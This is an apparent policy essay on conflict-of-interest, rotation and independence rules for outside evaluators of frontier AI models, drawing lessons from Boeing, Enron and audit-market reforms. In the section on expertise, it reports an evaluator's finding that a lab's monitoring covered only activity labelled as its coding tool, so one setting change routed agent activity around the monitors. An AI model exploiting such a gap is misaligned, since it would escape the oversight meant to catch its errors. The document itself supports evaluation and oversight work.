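Boeing's 737 MAX went through this system. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. In September 2020, the majority staff of the House transportation committee reported several instances in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to tell the agency about safety concerns. Some had raised a concern only inside Boeing. A 2016 Boeing survey suggests why, since 39% of the representatives who answered perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2019, an international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had also found signs of undue pressure and recommended that these engineers be able to speak openly to the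 FAA without fear of punishment.

The inquiries disagreed about whether delegation itself was at fault. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that delegation was appropriate and effective. Congress kept it, but passed a law that December requiring the FAA to approve each company representative and penalising managers who interfere with them. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, since the company could still punish a representative through pay or the order of furloughs.

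An AI developer's internal safety team is in a weaker position than Boeing's engineers were. No US regulator has to approve a frontier model before its sale, so the team's objections usually go no further than management unless an employee blows the whistle. A good internal team is still worth having because it knows where to look and finds faults early, but Boeing's experience suggests that outsiders can't count on hearing about them.

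### Disclosure

The lightest rule for an outside evaluator is to disclose its conflicts of interest. The AEF-1 standard requires this and counts financial dependence on the developer as a conflict. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it complies. It asks some for-profit companies to cover the cost of an assessment, accepts no money for other assessments, and discloses in its public reports which arrangement applied. It gives no developer organisational or financial control over its work.

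Disclosure doesn't exclude any evaluators, which suits a field with so few experts, but it leaves every incentive unchanged. A reader who learns that a developer covered SecureBio's costs can't tell how much to discount the findings, and a member of the public who distrusts the arrangement can't commission a second assessment from another evaluator.

### Fees, shares and other business

A ban on fees that depend on the result is the least controversial of the stronger rules. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the clause on annual compliance audits lets a developer pay its auditor but not make the payment, or its size, conditional on the findings. According to the news agency AFP, the researchers' letter of September 2026 also rules out any "other reward" that depends on the findings, which would cover a promise of deeper access in return for a favorable report. Brundage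 and colleagues support the ban but consider it insufficient, because auditors would still hope for future work.

A ban on shared ownership can apply to the auditing organisation or to its staff. The FRONTIER Act's audit clause bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, but for the auditor's staff, the bill only requires the audit report to list their conflicts of interest.

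AEF-1 is stricter about individuals. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, endorse its rule that anyone who directly owns shares in a company, or whose immediate family does, should not evaluate it. Brundage and colleagues would ban such shareholdings for lead auditors but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. They leave indirect holdings for later work, since anyone with an index fund may own a little of several AI developers.

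Kalkar and colleagues would also bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They borrow the idea from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors of US listed companies from providing certain other services to their audit clients. In the earlier worked example, the chance of discovery needed to make honesty pay would fall back from 25% to 10% if consulting were banned. Some pressure would remain because the auditor would still have $8 million of future audit profit to lose.

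A rule that copied only this ban would miss some of the most important business in AI. The ban covers what an auditor sells to its client, but Accenture's main commercial interest in Anthropic is probably selling Claude-based services to other companies. The rules for US financial auditors deal separately with business relationships between auditor and client, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The researchers' letter also covers such relationships, since it excludes evaluators with any "other significant commercial business" with frontier companies.

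### Cooling-off periods and rotation

Rules about money don't stop an evaluator from favoring a developer because she hopes it will hire her next year or because she has come to like its staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating staff between successive reviews and requiring a cooling-off period before an evaluator may join a developer she has assessed or one of its competitors. US law already requires senior bank examiners to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised, and requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to hand over after five years.

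People move between auditors and developers in both directions, and a rule may cover only one. California's AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, limits whom an auditor may assign to an audit. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the auditor may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was materially responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. This stops people from judging their own recent work, but it doesn't cover an auditor who plans to join the developer after the audit. A job offer already in hand would presumably count as an employment interest, which the law covers separately. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions.

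Developers frequently change their internal models and the systems that monitor them, so a former employee who has waited a year will know the company's people and habits better than its current software. Rotation also loses knowledge, since each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning, and it requires more staff than most evaluation organizations have. Where rotation isn't possible, Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators who don't work at the developer periodically review the embedded team's findings. This seems a sensible substitute for a group as small as METR.

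Some restrictions that seem to separate evaluators from AI companies make them more dependent on those companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that one measure under discussion would have prevented evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The measure was meant to protect trade secrets, but if it applied to whole organisations, it would leave an evaluator with a single client.

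### Bodies that may do nothing but evaluate

The strictest option is to limit an organisation to evaluation, so that it has no consulting income to protect and no product to sell. Few existing evaluators would qualify. Apollo Research sells a monitoring tool, and Goodfire sells its interpretability platform. Even METR does a good deal of research that isn't evaluation, although that is a much smaller worry.

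The FRONTIER Act comes close to this by requiring IVO applicants to demonstrate independence from "the artificial intelligence industry", not just from the developer they assess. Ohio's HB 628, a bill for voluntary IVO licences, contains a similar condition, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Neither bars an IVO from doing other work, but an auditor of Anthropic that made its money consulting for OpenAI would probably fail both conditions.

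Limiting a body to evaluation conflicts with another safeguard, a cap on how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields typically set this cap at 10% or 15% of annual fees. An evaluator that earned the same amount from each of six frontier developers would get about 17% of its income from each, which is over both limits. It would need seven equal clients to meet a 15% cap and ten to meet a 10% cap, and there may not be that many frontier developers to audit. The evaluator could also audit smaller AI companies, rely on donations, or sell something other than audits, but the strictest form of separation forbids the last option. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher cap.

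A body that only evaluates can also end up judging its own advice. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO must recommend corrective actions. After the developer describes its response, the IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate. An IVO that recommended the wrong repair would have to admit its mistake in that opinion. Kalkar and colleagues would have the IVO describe the problem and the evidence that would show it is fixed, and leave the developer to find the repair. This would keep evaluation more separate from advice.

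### What the laws, bills and standards require

The main texts on AI auditing combine these rules in different ways.

| Text | Status | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' letter, September 2026 | Voluntary | No ownership or governance by frontier companies, no other significant business with them, no reward that depends on findings | How much business is "significant" |
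| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | Disclosure of conflicts, no pay that depends on results, recusal of staff with direct shareholdings | Whether a disclosed business tie ever disqualifies an evaluator |
| Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 | Proposal | No direct shares for lead auditors, strict boundaries around consulting, no heavy reliance on one client, cooling-off in both directions | The size of the cap and the length of the cooling-off period |
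| FRONTIER Act, compliance audits (section 4(c)) | Bill | No financial interest in either direction, no pay conditional on results | Whether a sales partnership is a "financial interest" |
| FRONTIER Act, IVOs | Bill | Independence from the AI industry, reports on funding, the same duties for subcontractors | Most of the detail, which the Commerce Department would set by regulation |
| California AB 1405 | Law, binding from 2029 | No interest that would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity, no review of one's own work, the 12-month staff rule | Moves from auditor to developer |
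| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from 2028 | A "competent" and "financially independent" auditor | How much business with the developer is too much |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | "Adequately qualified independent external evaluators" | What makes an evaluator independent |

The private texts are mostly more specific than the public ones. Legislators have good reasons to use general words. A detailed list of forbidden ties would soon miss new ones, while AB 1405's test of what would reasonably impair objectivity can adapt. But someone has to apply a general test, and an auditor that wants the work will usually judge its own interests harmless. AB 1405 also treats licensed accountants and accounting firms in good standing as meeting some of its independence requirements. An accounting firm that both audits and installs AI would therefore answer partly to its profession's rules, which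 were not written with AI developers in mind.

The EU has left the most undecided. In mid-2026 the European Commission's AI Office was still inviting experts to a workshop on independence standards for external evaluators. The EU already has a detailed template in its Digital Services Act, which requires annual audits of very large online platforms. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, explains that auditors' independence under that law depends partly on the services they provided to the platform in the previous 12 months. Article 37 of the Act also covers the 12 months after the audit, forbids fees that depend on the result, and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with one platform. The Commission could carry most of this over to AI. But the Code excuses a developer that searches early for a suitable evaluator and fails to find one, so if a strict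 standard left fewer qualified evaluators, developers could use that excuse more often.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to write conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs. Those rules would matter more than usual because the bill would protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where its wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. That protection would remove much of L, the loss an auditor suffers when someone discovers that it concealed a fault, so the threat of losing its licence would have to deter concealment instead.

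### A consultancy that sells the developer's models

Accenture's Faculty business evaluates Anthropic's models, while the wider firm helps companies install them. Accenture would therefore fail the test in the researchers' letter, which AFP reports appeared on the same Friday that the Accenture deal was announced. It would probably also fail the test of Brundage and colleagues, unless separating Faculty from the rest of the firm counts as a strict enough boundary. Under AEF-1, Accenture could evaluate the models if it disclosed the relationship, kept staff with Anthropic shares off the project and met the standard's other conditions.

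The laws and bills are less clear. The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "financial interest." If a court took the phrase to mean only shares and loans, Accenture could carry out Anthropic's annual compliance audit, but not if the phrase also covered a profitable sales partnership or the billion dollars that each company expects to invest in their joint project. Accenture would have great difficulty becoming an IVO because much of its business depends on the AI industry.

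In Illinois, Accenture could argue that it is financially independent because Anthropic's fees would make up a tiny share of its revenue. California's objectivity test would probably exclude Accenture, but AB 1405 covers only audits of controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so Faculty's voluntary testing of Claude would most likely fall outside it. Whether Accenture would count as independent under the EU Code depends on standards that the AI Office has yet to settle.

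### A non-profit with free access

METR would satisfy nearly all the clauses about money. It accepts no fees from developers, no developer owns it, and its free access and tokens are not formally a reward for favourable findings. It would probably qualify under the researchers' letter, AEF-1, Brundage and colleagues' criteria, the FRONTIER Act's audit clause and the Illinois law. California's test covers "other" interests as well as financial ones, so a critic could argue that enough free tokens would impair METR's objectivity. An auditor could reduce this doubt by reporting what the tokens would have cost at the developer's public prices.

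METR's donors are a separate concern. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reports. METR says that it refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Most of the clauses cover an evaluator's relationship with the developer and would not reach a donor who holds the developer's shares. The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to report its funding sources, so regulators could at least examine such a tie before granting a licence. California's SB 813 also requires a designated IVO to report annually on funding sources that bear on its independence.

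None of this removes METR's dependence on access. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both of the state's auditing laws, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. A legal right of access could solve this, but a ban on conflicts of interest can't. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to give their auditors timely access to the people, records and systems they reasonably need. Developers could still require reviews to take place on their own premises and restrict note-taking. The researchers' letter asks companies to admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as their own safety staff, which would make it more obvious if a company excluded one.

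Technology can also reduce how much evaluators and developers must entrust to each other. AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage runs, tested Google's Gemini model using encrypted prompts inside a secure computing environment. According to MINT Research, Google could not see the questions, and AVERI could not see the model's weights. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. This kept Google from preparing its model for the test. But the test still required Google's consent, and AVERI reported its results to Google confidentially, without publishing a safety score.

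### A firm that works mainly for the developer's researchers

Goodfire's work at OpenAI is harder to classify, because it mostly serves OpenAI's own staff. If it counts as evaluation, the researchers' letter allows OpenAI to pay for it. If it counts as a commercial service, it would disqualify Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI. AEF-1 could accommodate Goodfire if the firm disclosed the relationship. Kalkar and colleagues would not let Goodfire sell OpenAI advice and also act as its IVO. Even if it sold no advice, a firm that makes tools for AI developers would struggle to prove its independence from the industry.

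The most useful test here is AB 1405's ban on auditors evaluating their own prior work. Once Goodfire's analysis has influenced how OpenAI trains a model, Goodfire should not audit that training. It could still audit something it had no part in, provided its other dealings with OpenAI didn't impair its objectivity. Whether Goodfire counted as "financially independent" in Illinois would depend on how much of its income came from OpenAI, and the EU Code again doesn't settle the question.

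The FRONTIER Act's audit clause would probably admit Goodfire today, but it would have excluded the firm if OpenAI had bought it, as OpenAI reportedly considered doing. Even before any purchase, the owners of a small evaluator may hope that a developer will buy them out, and an unfavorable report could hurt their chances. Cooling-off rules cover individuals who want a job at a developer, but not companies that want to sell themselves to one. Lawmakers could close this gap by barring a developer from buying its auditor for a year or two after an audit.

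### A government institute

Britain's AISI and the American CAISI would pass every commercial test in the table because they have no shareholders and don't depend on developers' fees. Brundage and colleagues include government bodies among possible auditors, but they also want auditors to be free from political influence, and a minister who hopes to attract AI investment could pressure an institute. A more practical obstacle is that the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act's audit clause both require the developer to retain a third party, and a government institute isn't normally for hire.

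An institute might also have too many roles. A congressional discussion draft from June 2026 would have made CAISI the main licensor of IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues think that a body that licenses evaluators should not do evaluations itself, because it would be supervising organisations that do the same work. To follow that rule under the draft, CAISI would have had to choose between testing models and licensing IVOs.

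Governments can depend on each other for access, as well as on developers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines an international exercise in testing AI agents that included Kenya. Kenya got its access through the exercise, and the public record does not show how long that access would last or whether Kenya could renew it. An institute in that position has no commercial tie to any developer, but it may be unable to repeat a test once its partners stop providing access. The paper recommends that each participant receive models and computing power directly, under written multi-year terms.

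### Does separation throw away the experts?

Strict independence rules would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. Many have worked for developers, and Brundage and colleagues point out that many own shares in these companies. Charnock and colleagues consider excluding everyone with earlier ties to a developer impractical and undesirable.

METR's pilot assessment at Anthropic in March 2026 shows how much detailed knowledge of a system can matter. One flaw METR found, according to Charnock and colleagues, was that Anthropic's monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool, so changing a single setting was enough to route an agent's activity around the monitors. METR considered some of the vulnerabilities "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Yet the tester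 worked for METR and had only three weeks on site. Good access can give an outsider some of the knowledge they lack, and the developer's current employees can supply more in interviews without having any say in the verdict.

Former employees can also contribute without leading an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that someone who has recently left a developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, while a lead auditor without such ties takes responsibility for the conclusions. They recognise that the lead auditor could end up leading in name only, while the subcontractor does all the real work. Their proposal to require lead auditors to sign their findings should discourage this, since few people want to sign work they don't understand. The field also loses less expertise to a cooling-off period than to a permanent ban, because the expert can return when the period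 ends.

Keeping the experts means keeping their social ties to developers, which financial rules can't remove. Kalkar and colleagues fear these ties will produce a "monoculture" of ideas about risk. Adding people from other fields would probably help more than lengthening the cooling-off period.

The case for strict rules is therefore stronger for organisations than for individuals. If Accenture could not evaluate a model it helps to sell, Faculty's engineers could still do the same work for another employer. But a long ban on former OpenAI staff would keep their knowledge out of every audit of OpenAI until the ban expired. Yet the FRONTIER Act could rule out the compromise Brundage and colleagues propose, because a subcontractor must meet the same conflict-of-interest requirements as the IVO that hires it. The Commerce Department could avoid this by letting recent employees answer defined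 technical questions, with their ties disclosed in the report, while barring them from leading the assessment or signing its conclusions.

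## Does separation leave more auditors to choose from, or fewer?

A rule against conflicts of interest shortens the list of auditors at first. If Accenture may not audit a model that it helps to sell, Anthropic has one fewer candidate. Over a few years the rule may lengthen the list, because firms that sell only audits would face less competition from firms that can afford to lose money on audits because they also sell consulting. The net effect depends mostly on how many qualified auditors exist at the start and whether each may work for more than one developer.

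### Selling audits and advice together

Economies of scope are the savings, or the extra knowledge, that a firm gains by selling several services. For example, Accenture knows how companies use Claude, and Anthropic values that knowledge in an evaluator. If a rule splits such a firm, each half has to buy or relearn what the other half knows.

These gains are hard to measure even in accounting, which has far more data. Dan Simunic, in *Auditing, Consulting, and Auditor Independence* (1984), found that companies that bought consulting from their auditor paid higher audit fees than those that didn't. He took this as a sign that knowledge passed between the two services, which could make auditing cheaper to produce, so that clients may buy more of it. But a company that is taking over a rival or replacing its computer systems needs more auditing and more consulting, so its audit fees could be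 higher without any shared knowledge.

Separate firms can recover some of the lost breadth by working together. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracts and consortia for audits that need more kinds of expertise than one organisation has. A consortium costs more to run than a single firm, but its members don't have to sell the developer anything beyond their part of the audit.

Combined firms can also win audits by underpricing them. Suppose an audit costs any competent firm $2 million, and a consultancy expects the audit to bring in $1.5 million of profit from other work for the same client. It can charge $600,000 for the audit and still make $100,000 overall. A specialist that charged the same would lose $1.4 million. If the law bars auditors from consulting for their audit clients, neither firm can charge much less than $2 million for long, so the specialist can compete. The developer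 pays more for the audit, but its auditor has less reason to please it.

However, the consultancy may leave the audit market. If it has to choose between $1.5 million of consulting profit and an audit that barely covers its costs, it will probably keep the consulting. Accenture would probably do the same if it had to choose between evaluating Claude and helping companies install it. A ban can therefore drive out the firms with the most staff before specialists have grown enough to replace them.

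In frontier AI, a commercial specialist today is more likely to lose work to a charity than to a consultancy. METR charges developers nothing, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that Transluce is taking no payment for its six weeks at OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Rules about consulting would not help a specialist compete with free work. The ban should matter more for the compliance audits that Illinois will require from 2028, since accounting firms and consultancies are likely to seek that work.

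### Three developers and six evaluators

Suppose three developers each need two evaluators, and six organisations are qualified. If no evaluator may serve two developers, all six must be hired. Developers that sign earlier have more choice, but the group as a whole has none, and no developer can replace an evaluator that turns out to be weak. If two of the six are also barred because of their other business, only four remain, and two of the six positions stay empty.

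If evaluators may serve several developers, each developer has four candidates for its two places, which allows six possible pairs. Barring the two conflicted organisations reduces choice, since all six organisations would have allowed 15 pairs. Every place can still be filled, and the conflict rule leaves work undone only when combined with exclusivity.

This assumes the four have enough people for six jobs. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI and METR's work at Anthropic each take six people. If METR placed a team of that size with each of five developers, it would need 30 people. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so its other research would suffer.

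It also assumes that one evaluator can do another's job. SecureBio can't replace Apollo, because testing whether a model helps someone make a pathogen takes different skills from testing whether it schemes. Suppose that three of the six evaluators specialise in biology and three in loss of control, and each developer needs one of each. If both barred organisations are biology specialists, four evaluators remain, but all three developers have to use the same one for biology.

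A narrower conflict rule avoids much of this loss. If the two organisations do business only with developer A, the rule can bar them from evaluating A but still let them work for B and C. All six places can then be filled, even under exclusivity. The FRONTIER Act's audit clause works this way, since it covers ties between a developer and its own auditor. The bill's requirement that IVOs be independent of the whole AI industry is closer to the broader rule, which leaves places empty.

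The researchers' letter of September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, would reduce the supply of evaluators and increase demand for them. Its ban on other significant business would rule out some candidates, and its request for several evaluators at each company would create more positions to fill. The heads of Transluce and Vals AI and staff at METR and SecureBio signed it, all in a personal capacity. Their organisations would gain from a rule that kept consultancies out, so the signatories are poorly placed to judge whether enough evaluators would remain, though this doesn't make the rule wrong.

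### May one evaluator serve two rivals?

The exclusivity in the example comes from the measure that Reuters reported was under discussion in October 2026. To protect trade secrets, it would have kept evaluators embedded at one laboratory out of the others. If it had applied to organisations, METR would have had to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. It evidently did not, since METR was already working inside Anthropic when OpenAI signed it up in November. OpenAI also said that it would keep working with "multiple independent third parties", according to ITPro. A restriction on individuals could still exist, and would be easier to defend.

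Financial auditors have long worked for companies that compete with each other. Ernst & Young (EY) audits the accounts of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta, which are rivals in several markets. It assigns them different teams, restricts who can open each client's files, and owes each client a duty of confidentiality. If each company had insisted on an auditor that worked for none of the others, they would have needed all four of the largest accounting firms, leaving none for a fifth competitor.

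The comparison somewhat understates the risk of leaks in AI auditing. A company's accounts become public within months, and knowing a rival's tax position doesn't help anyone train a model. But a method that makes training twice as efficient might be worth billions, and a researcher can learn it in one conversation and remember it even if the files are locked. Barriers are also harder to maintain in an organisation of 50 people who know each other and discuss their work than in a firm of several hundred thousand.

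The obvious compromise is to restrict individual staff rather than organisations. An evaluator could keep separate teams for Anthropic and OpenAI, and bar members of each team from working on the other company for some months after they finish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cool-off periods among its protocols. A short period would barely limit whom an evaluator could assign, but a long one could make many of a small evaluator's staff unavailable, and a long enough one would have nearly the same effect as exclusivity.

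Developers can also restrict movement between laboratories without an exclusivity clause. Transluce reports that OpenAI can screen members of an embedded team for conflicts of interest. OpenAI might well regard recent work inside Anthropic as a conflict. If developers reject people for that reason, evaluators will stop sending experienced staff from one laboratory to the next.

Evaluators are valuable partly because they have seen more than one company. Someone who has examined the monitoring systems at both Anthropic and OpenAI can tell whether a weakness is normal for the industry or unusually bad. This economy of scope across clients creates much less of a conflict than selling advice and audits to the same client. Limiting each evaluator to one company would eliminate this benefit to protect secrets that a rule about individuals could protect nearly as well.

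### Arthur Andersen and the four that remained

Financial audit has the longest record of separation. Eight large firms dominated it in the 1980s. Mergers in 1989 and 1998 reduced them to five, so most of the concentration came before any strict rule on consulting.

Arthur Andersen was one of the five. It audited Enron, an energy trader that collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as regulators began to investigate, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen gave up auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then little of the firm remained.

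Separating a firm's audit and consulting businesses doesn't keep them separate if the auditors are allowed to start selling advice again. Andersen's consulting arm broke away in 2000 after a long dispute over how to share profits, and became Accenture on 1 January 2001. The auditors had meanwhile built a new consulting business. Of the four surviving firms, EY sold its consulting business in 2000, KPMG floated its own in 2001 and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) sold its in 2002, and all three later built new ones.

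Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The Act bars auditors from selling certain services to their audit clients, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, internal audit and legal work. Auditors may still sell a client most tax services if its audit committee approves them first, and may sell any service to companies they don't audit. The Act also created a public body to inspect auditors.

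Services other than auditing brought in about half of auditors' fees in 2002, but only roughly a fifth within a few years. Even so, no specialist firm grew large enough to challenge Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported that the Big Four audited 98% of US listed companies with annual revenues above $1 billion. They still audit nearly every company in the S&P 500. Smaller auditors did gain small clients. The Big Four's share of the smallest listed companies fell from 44% to 22% between 2002 and 2006, partly because new rules on internal controls gave the large firms more work than they could handle.

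The independence rules can leave a large company with fewer than four firms to choose from. If Deloitte audits the company, PwC runs its internal audit and EY is installing its accounting system, only KPMG can take over the audit without first giving up other work. In the GAO's survey, 82% of the large companies that answered thought they had at most three firms to choose from. A company can widen its choice by ending some of the consulting before it invites bids, but it has to plan for this.

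Prosecutors may also be more reluctant to act when so few firms remain. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters, and the Justice Department accepted a $456 million settlement and agreed to defer prosecution. An indictment might have destroyed the firm, and many observers believed that the prospect of having only three large audit firms left influenced the decision. If so, the loss of one auditor lowered the penalty that the others could expect for hiding a fault, which is L in the earlier inequality.

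### What did the studies find?

In *Competition in the Audit Market* (2015), Joseph Gerakos and Chad Syverson used companies' choices of auditor to infer how much each company valued one auditor over another, and then calculated the effect of removing a Big Four firm. They estimated that American companies would lose the equivalent of $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year because some could no longer hire the auditor that suited them best. Higher fees could add another $300 million to $500 million. US listed companies paid about $11 billion in total for audits in 2010.

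By the same method, one kind of separation, a rule forcing companies to change auditors every ten years, would cost those companies about $2.7 billion a year, more than losing an audit firm altogether. This figure measures the loss to the companies that hire auditors, not to investors. The model can't distinguish clients that prefer an auditor for its expertise from those that prefer it for its leniency, and investors would want the lenient auditor's clients to lose their preferred auditor.

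Studies of audit quality have not produced a clear case for banning auditors from selling other services. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam studied companies in financial distress. They reasoned that an auditor protecting its consulting income would be less willing to warn investors that a client might fail, but found no significant relationship between fees for other services and these warnings. Also in 2002, Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found that companies that paid their auditors relatively more for other work showed more signs of managing their reported profits. Later researchers found that this result depended on how the fees and profits were measured.

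William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz came closest to testing the Sarbanes-Oxley list of banned services. In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004), they used unpublished data to compare the fees companies paid their auditors with whether those companies later had to correct their accounts. Fees for two of the banned services, information system design and internal audit, had no consistent relationship with corrections. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditor had fewer corrections, perhaps because tax work taught the auditor something useful. Companies that bought more of some unspecified services had more corrections.

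None of these studies assigned consulting to companies at random, and their measures are crude, since an auditor can soften a judgement without causing a correction years later. Still, the results are a reason to choose the banned services carefully. In AI, it is plainly dangerous for an auditor to judge safeguards it designed for the developer. Running a training course for the developer's staff probably isn't, so banning that too would give up knowledge and candidates for little benefit.

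In 2022 EY announced a plan to split its audit and consulting businesses worldwide, but it abandoned the plan in April 2023 after its American leaders objected. One of the main disputes was over the tax specialists, whom both businesses wanted, because auditing a large company requires a good deal of tax knowledge. This dispute is evidence that some of the economies of scope are real.

### Britain's attempt to have both

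In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tried to separate auditors from consulting and increase choice at the same time. It studied the market after the January 2018 collapse of Carillion, a construction and outsourcing company that KPMG had audited throughout its existence. At the time, the Big Four audited 97% of the FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, and earned at least three-quarters of their UK revenue from other services. Grant Thornton, one of the larger firms outside the Big Four, had recently stopped bidding for these audits because it so rarely won.

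In its final report in April 2019, the CMA proposed two main remedies. Most FTSE 350 companies would have to appoint two auditors to work jointly, at least one of them from outside the Big Four. This would give smaller firms experience of large clients without requiring any company to rely on them alone. The Big Four would also have to run their audit practices separately from the rest of the firm, with separate management and accounts, and pay audit partners only from audit profits. The CMA did not propose a complete break-up, partly because auditors need specialists from elsewhere in the firm.

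The government made neither remedy law. In 2021 it replaced the joint audit proposal with a weaker one, "managed shared audit", in which a smaller firm would audit some of a company's subsidiaries and a Big Four firm would keep overall responsibility. It never legislated for that either, and in January 2026 ministers shelved the planned audit reform bill.

Operational separation went ahead by agreement. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK audit regulator, published principles in July 2020 and asked the Big Four to meet them by mid-2024. Each firm now has a board with independent members to oversee its audit practice, and publishes separate results for auditing. One aim is to end any lasting subsidy between the audit practice and the rest of the firm, which directly addresses the problem of underpriced audits.

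Smaller firms have gained a little ground and now audit around one in ten FTSE 350 companies, mostly the smaller ones, but the Big Four still collect nearly all the fees. Britain is therefore a fair test of separation without the joint audits meant to create competitors, and separation there has done little to increase choice for the largest companies.

Joint audits have a mixed record elsewhere. France has long required them for companies that publish group accounts, and Mazars, a firm outside the Big Four, grew large there partly by sharing such audits. Denmark dropped its requirement in 2005. Cédric Lesage, Nicole Ratzinger-Sakel and Jaana Kettunen found that joint audits there were associated with higher fees but not with measurably better accounts. AI developers could still use joint audits to train new evaluators, for example by pairing METR with a less experienced group. The extra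 fee would then pay for a second opinion and for training a future competitor.

### Audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act quickly created a new audit market. Article 37's 12-month limits on an auditor's other services cover only services related to the matters under audit, so an auditor may sell the platform unrelated advice and may already audit its accounts.

The first reports appeared in late 2024, and the Big Four had done most of the work. EY, which was already the financial auditor of Google and Meta, audited both companies' services. KPMG audited TikTok. X and Wikipedia chose firms outside the Big Four. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a London start-up that specialises in auditing AI.

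A platform whose accounts EY already audits can save months of introductions by also hiring EY for its Article 37 audit, and the article permits this economy of scope. A stricter rule would have barred EY from doing these audits for Google and Meta. But each of the other three large firms also had platforms as clients, and few specialists had enough staff to audit hundreds of legal duties across a service with more than a billion users. Some platforms might well have been left without an auditor.

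There is little evidence on price. Article 37 doesn't require audit reports to state the fee, and without published fees, outsiders can't tell whether any auditor charged less in the hope of selling something else. Before the law passed, the Commission expected each audit to cost between tens of thousands of euros and about half a million a year.

More is public about the quality of the audits. Several platforms received a negative overall opinion, which under the Commission's rules follows from failing a single audited duty, so paying the auditor did not guarantee a favourable opinion. But auditors had no settled standard for vague duties such as reducing "systemic risks", so they had to devise much of the test themselves. In some reports they also declined to judge matters that the Commission was already investigating, which were often the ones the public most wanted to know about. AI auditors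 will have the same difficulty with safety frameworks, however independent they are.

### When a developer buys the evaluator

When a developer buys an evaluator, the opposite of separation happens, because the people who judge models then work for a company that sells them. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose tools test AI applications for security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used those tools. OpenAI plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents, and has promised to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source version.

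Promptfoo sells testing tools to businesses and does not audit frontier developers, so OpenAI's purchase did not remove an auditor like METR or Apollo. But it put a widely used test of AI products under the control of a company that sells them. Customers can inspect the open-source code for bias towards OpenAI's models, but they can't inspect how OpenAI decides which features to reserve for Frontier or how quickly to add support for a rival's newest model.

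Goodfire would have been a more serious loss. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with the firm several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was trying to understand why its models had caused security breaches. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February, less than a quarter of the price OpenAI was discussing.

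Goodfire's managers thought the firm could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's account of the same report, *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. This commercial reason for neutrality is perhaps more reliable than principle, but it holds only while Goodfire expects enough business from OpenAI's rivals, and a higher offer could outweigh it.

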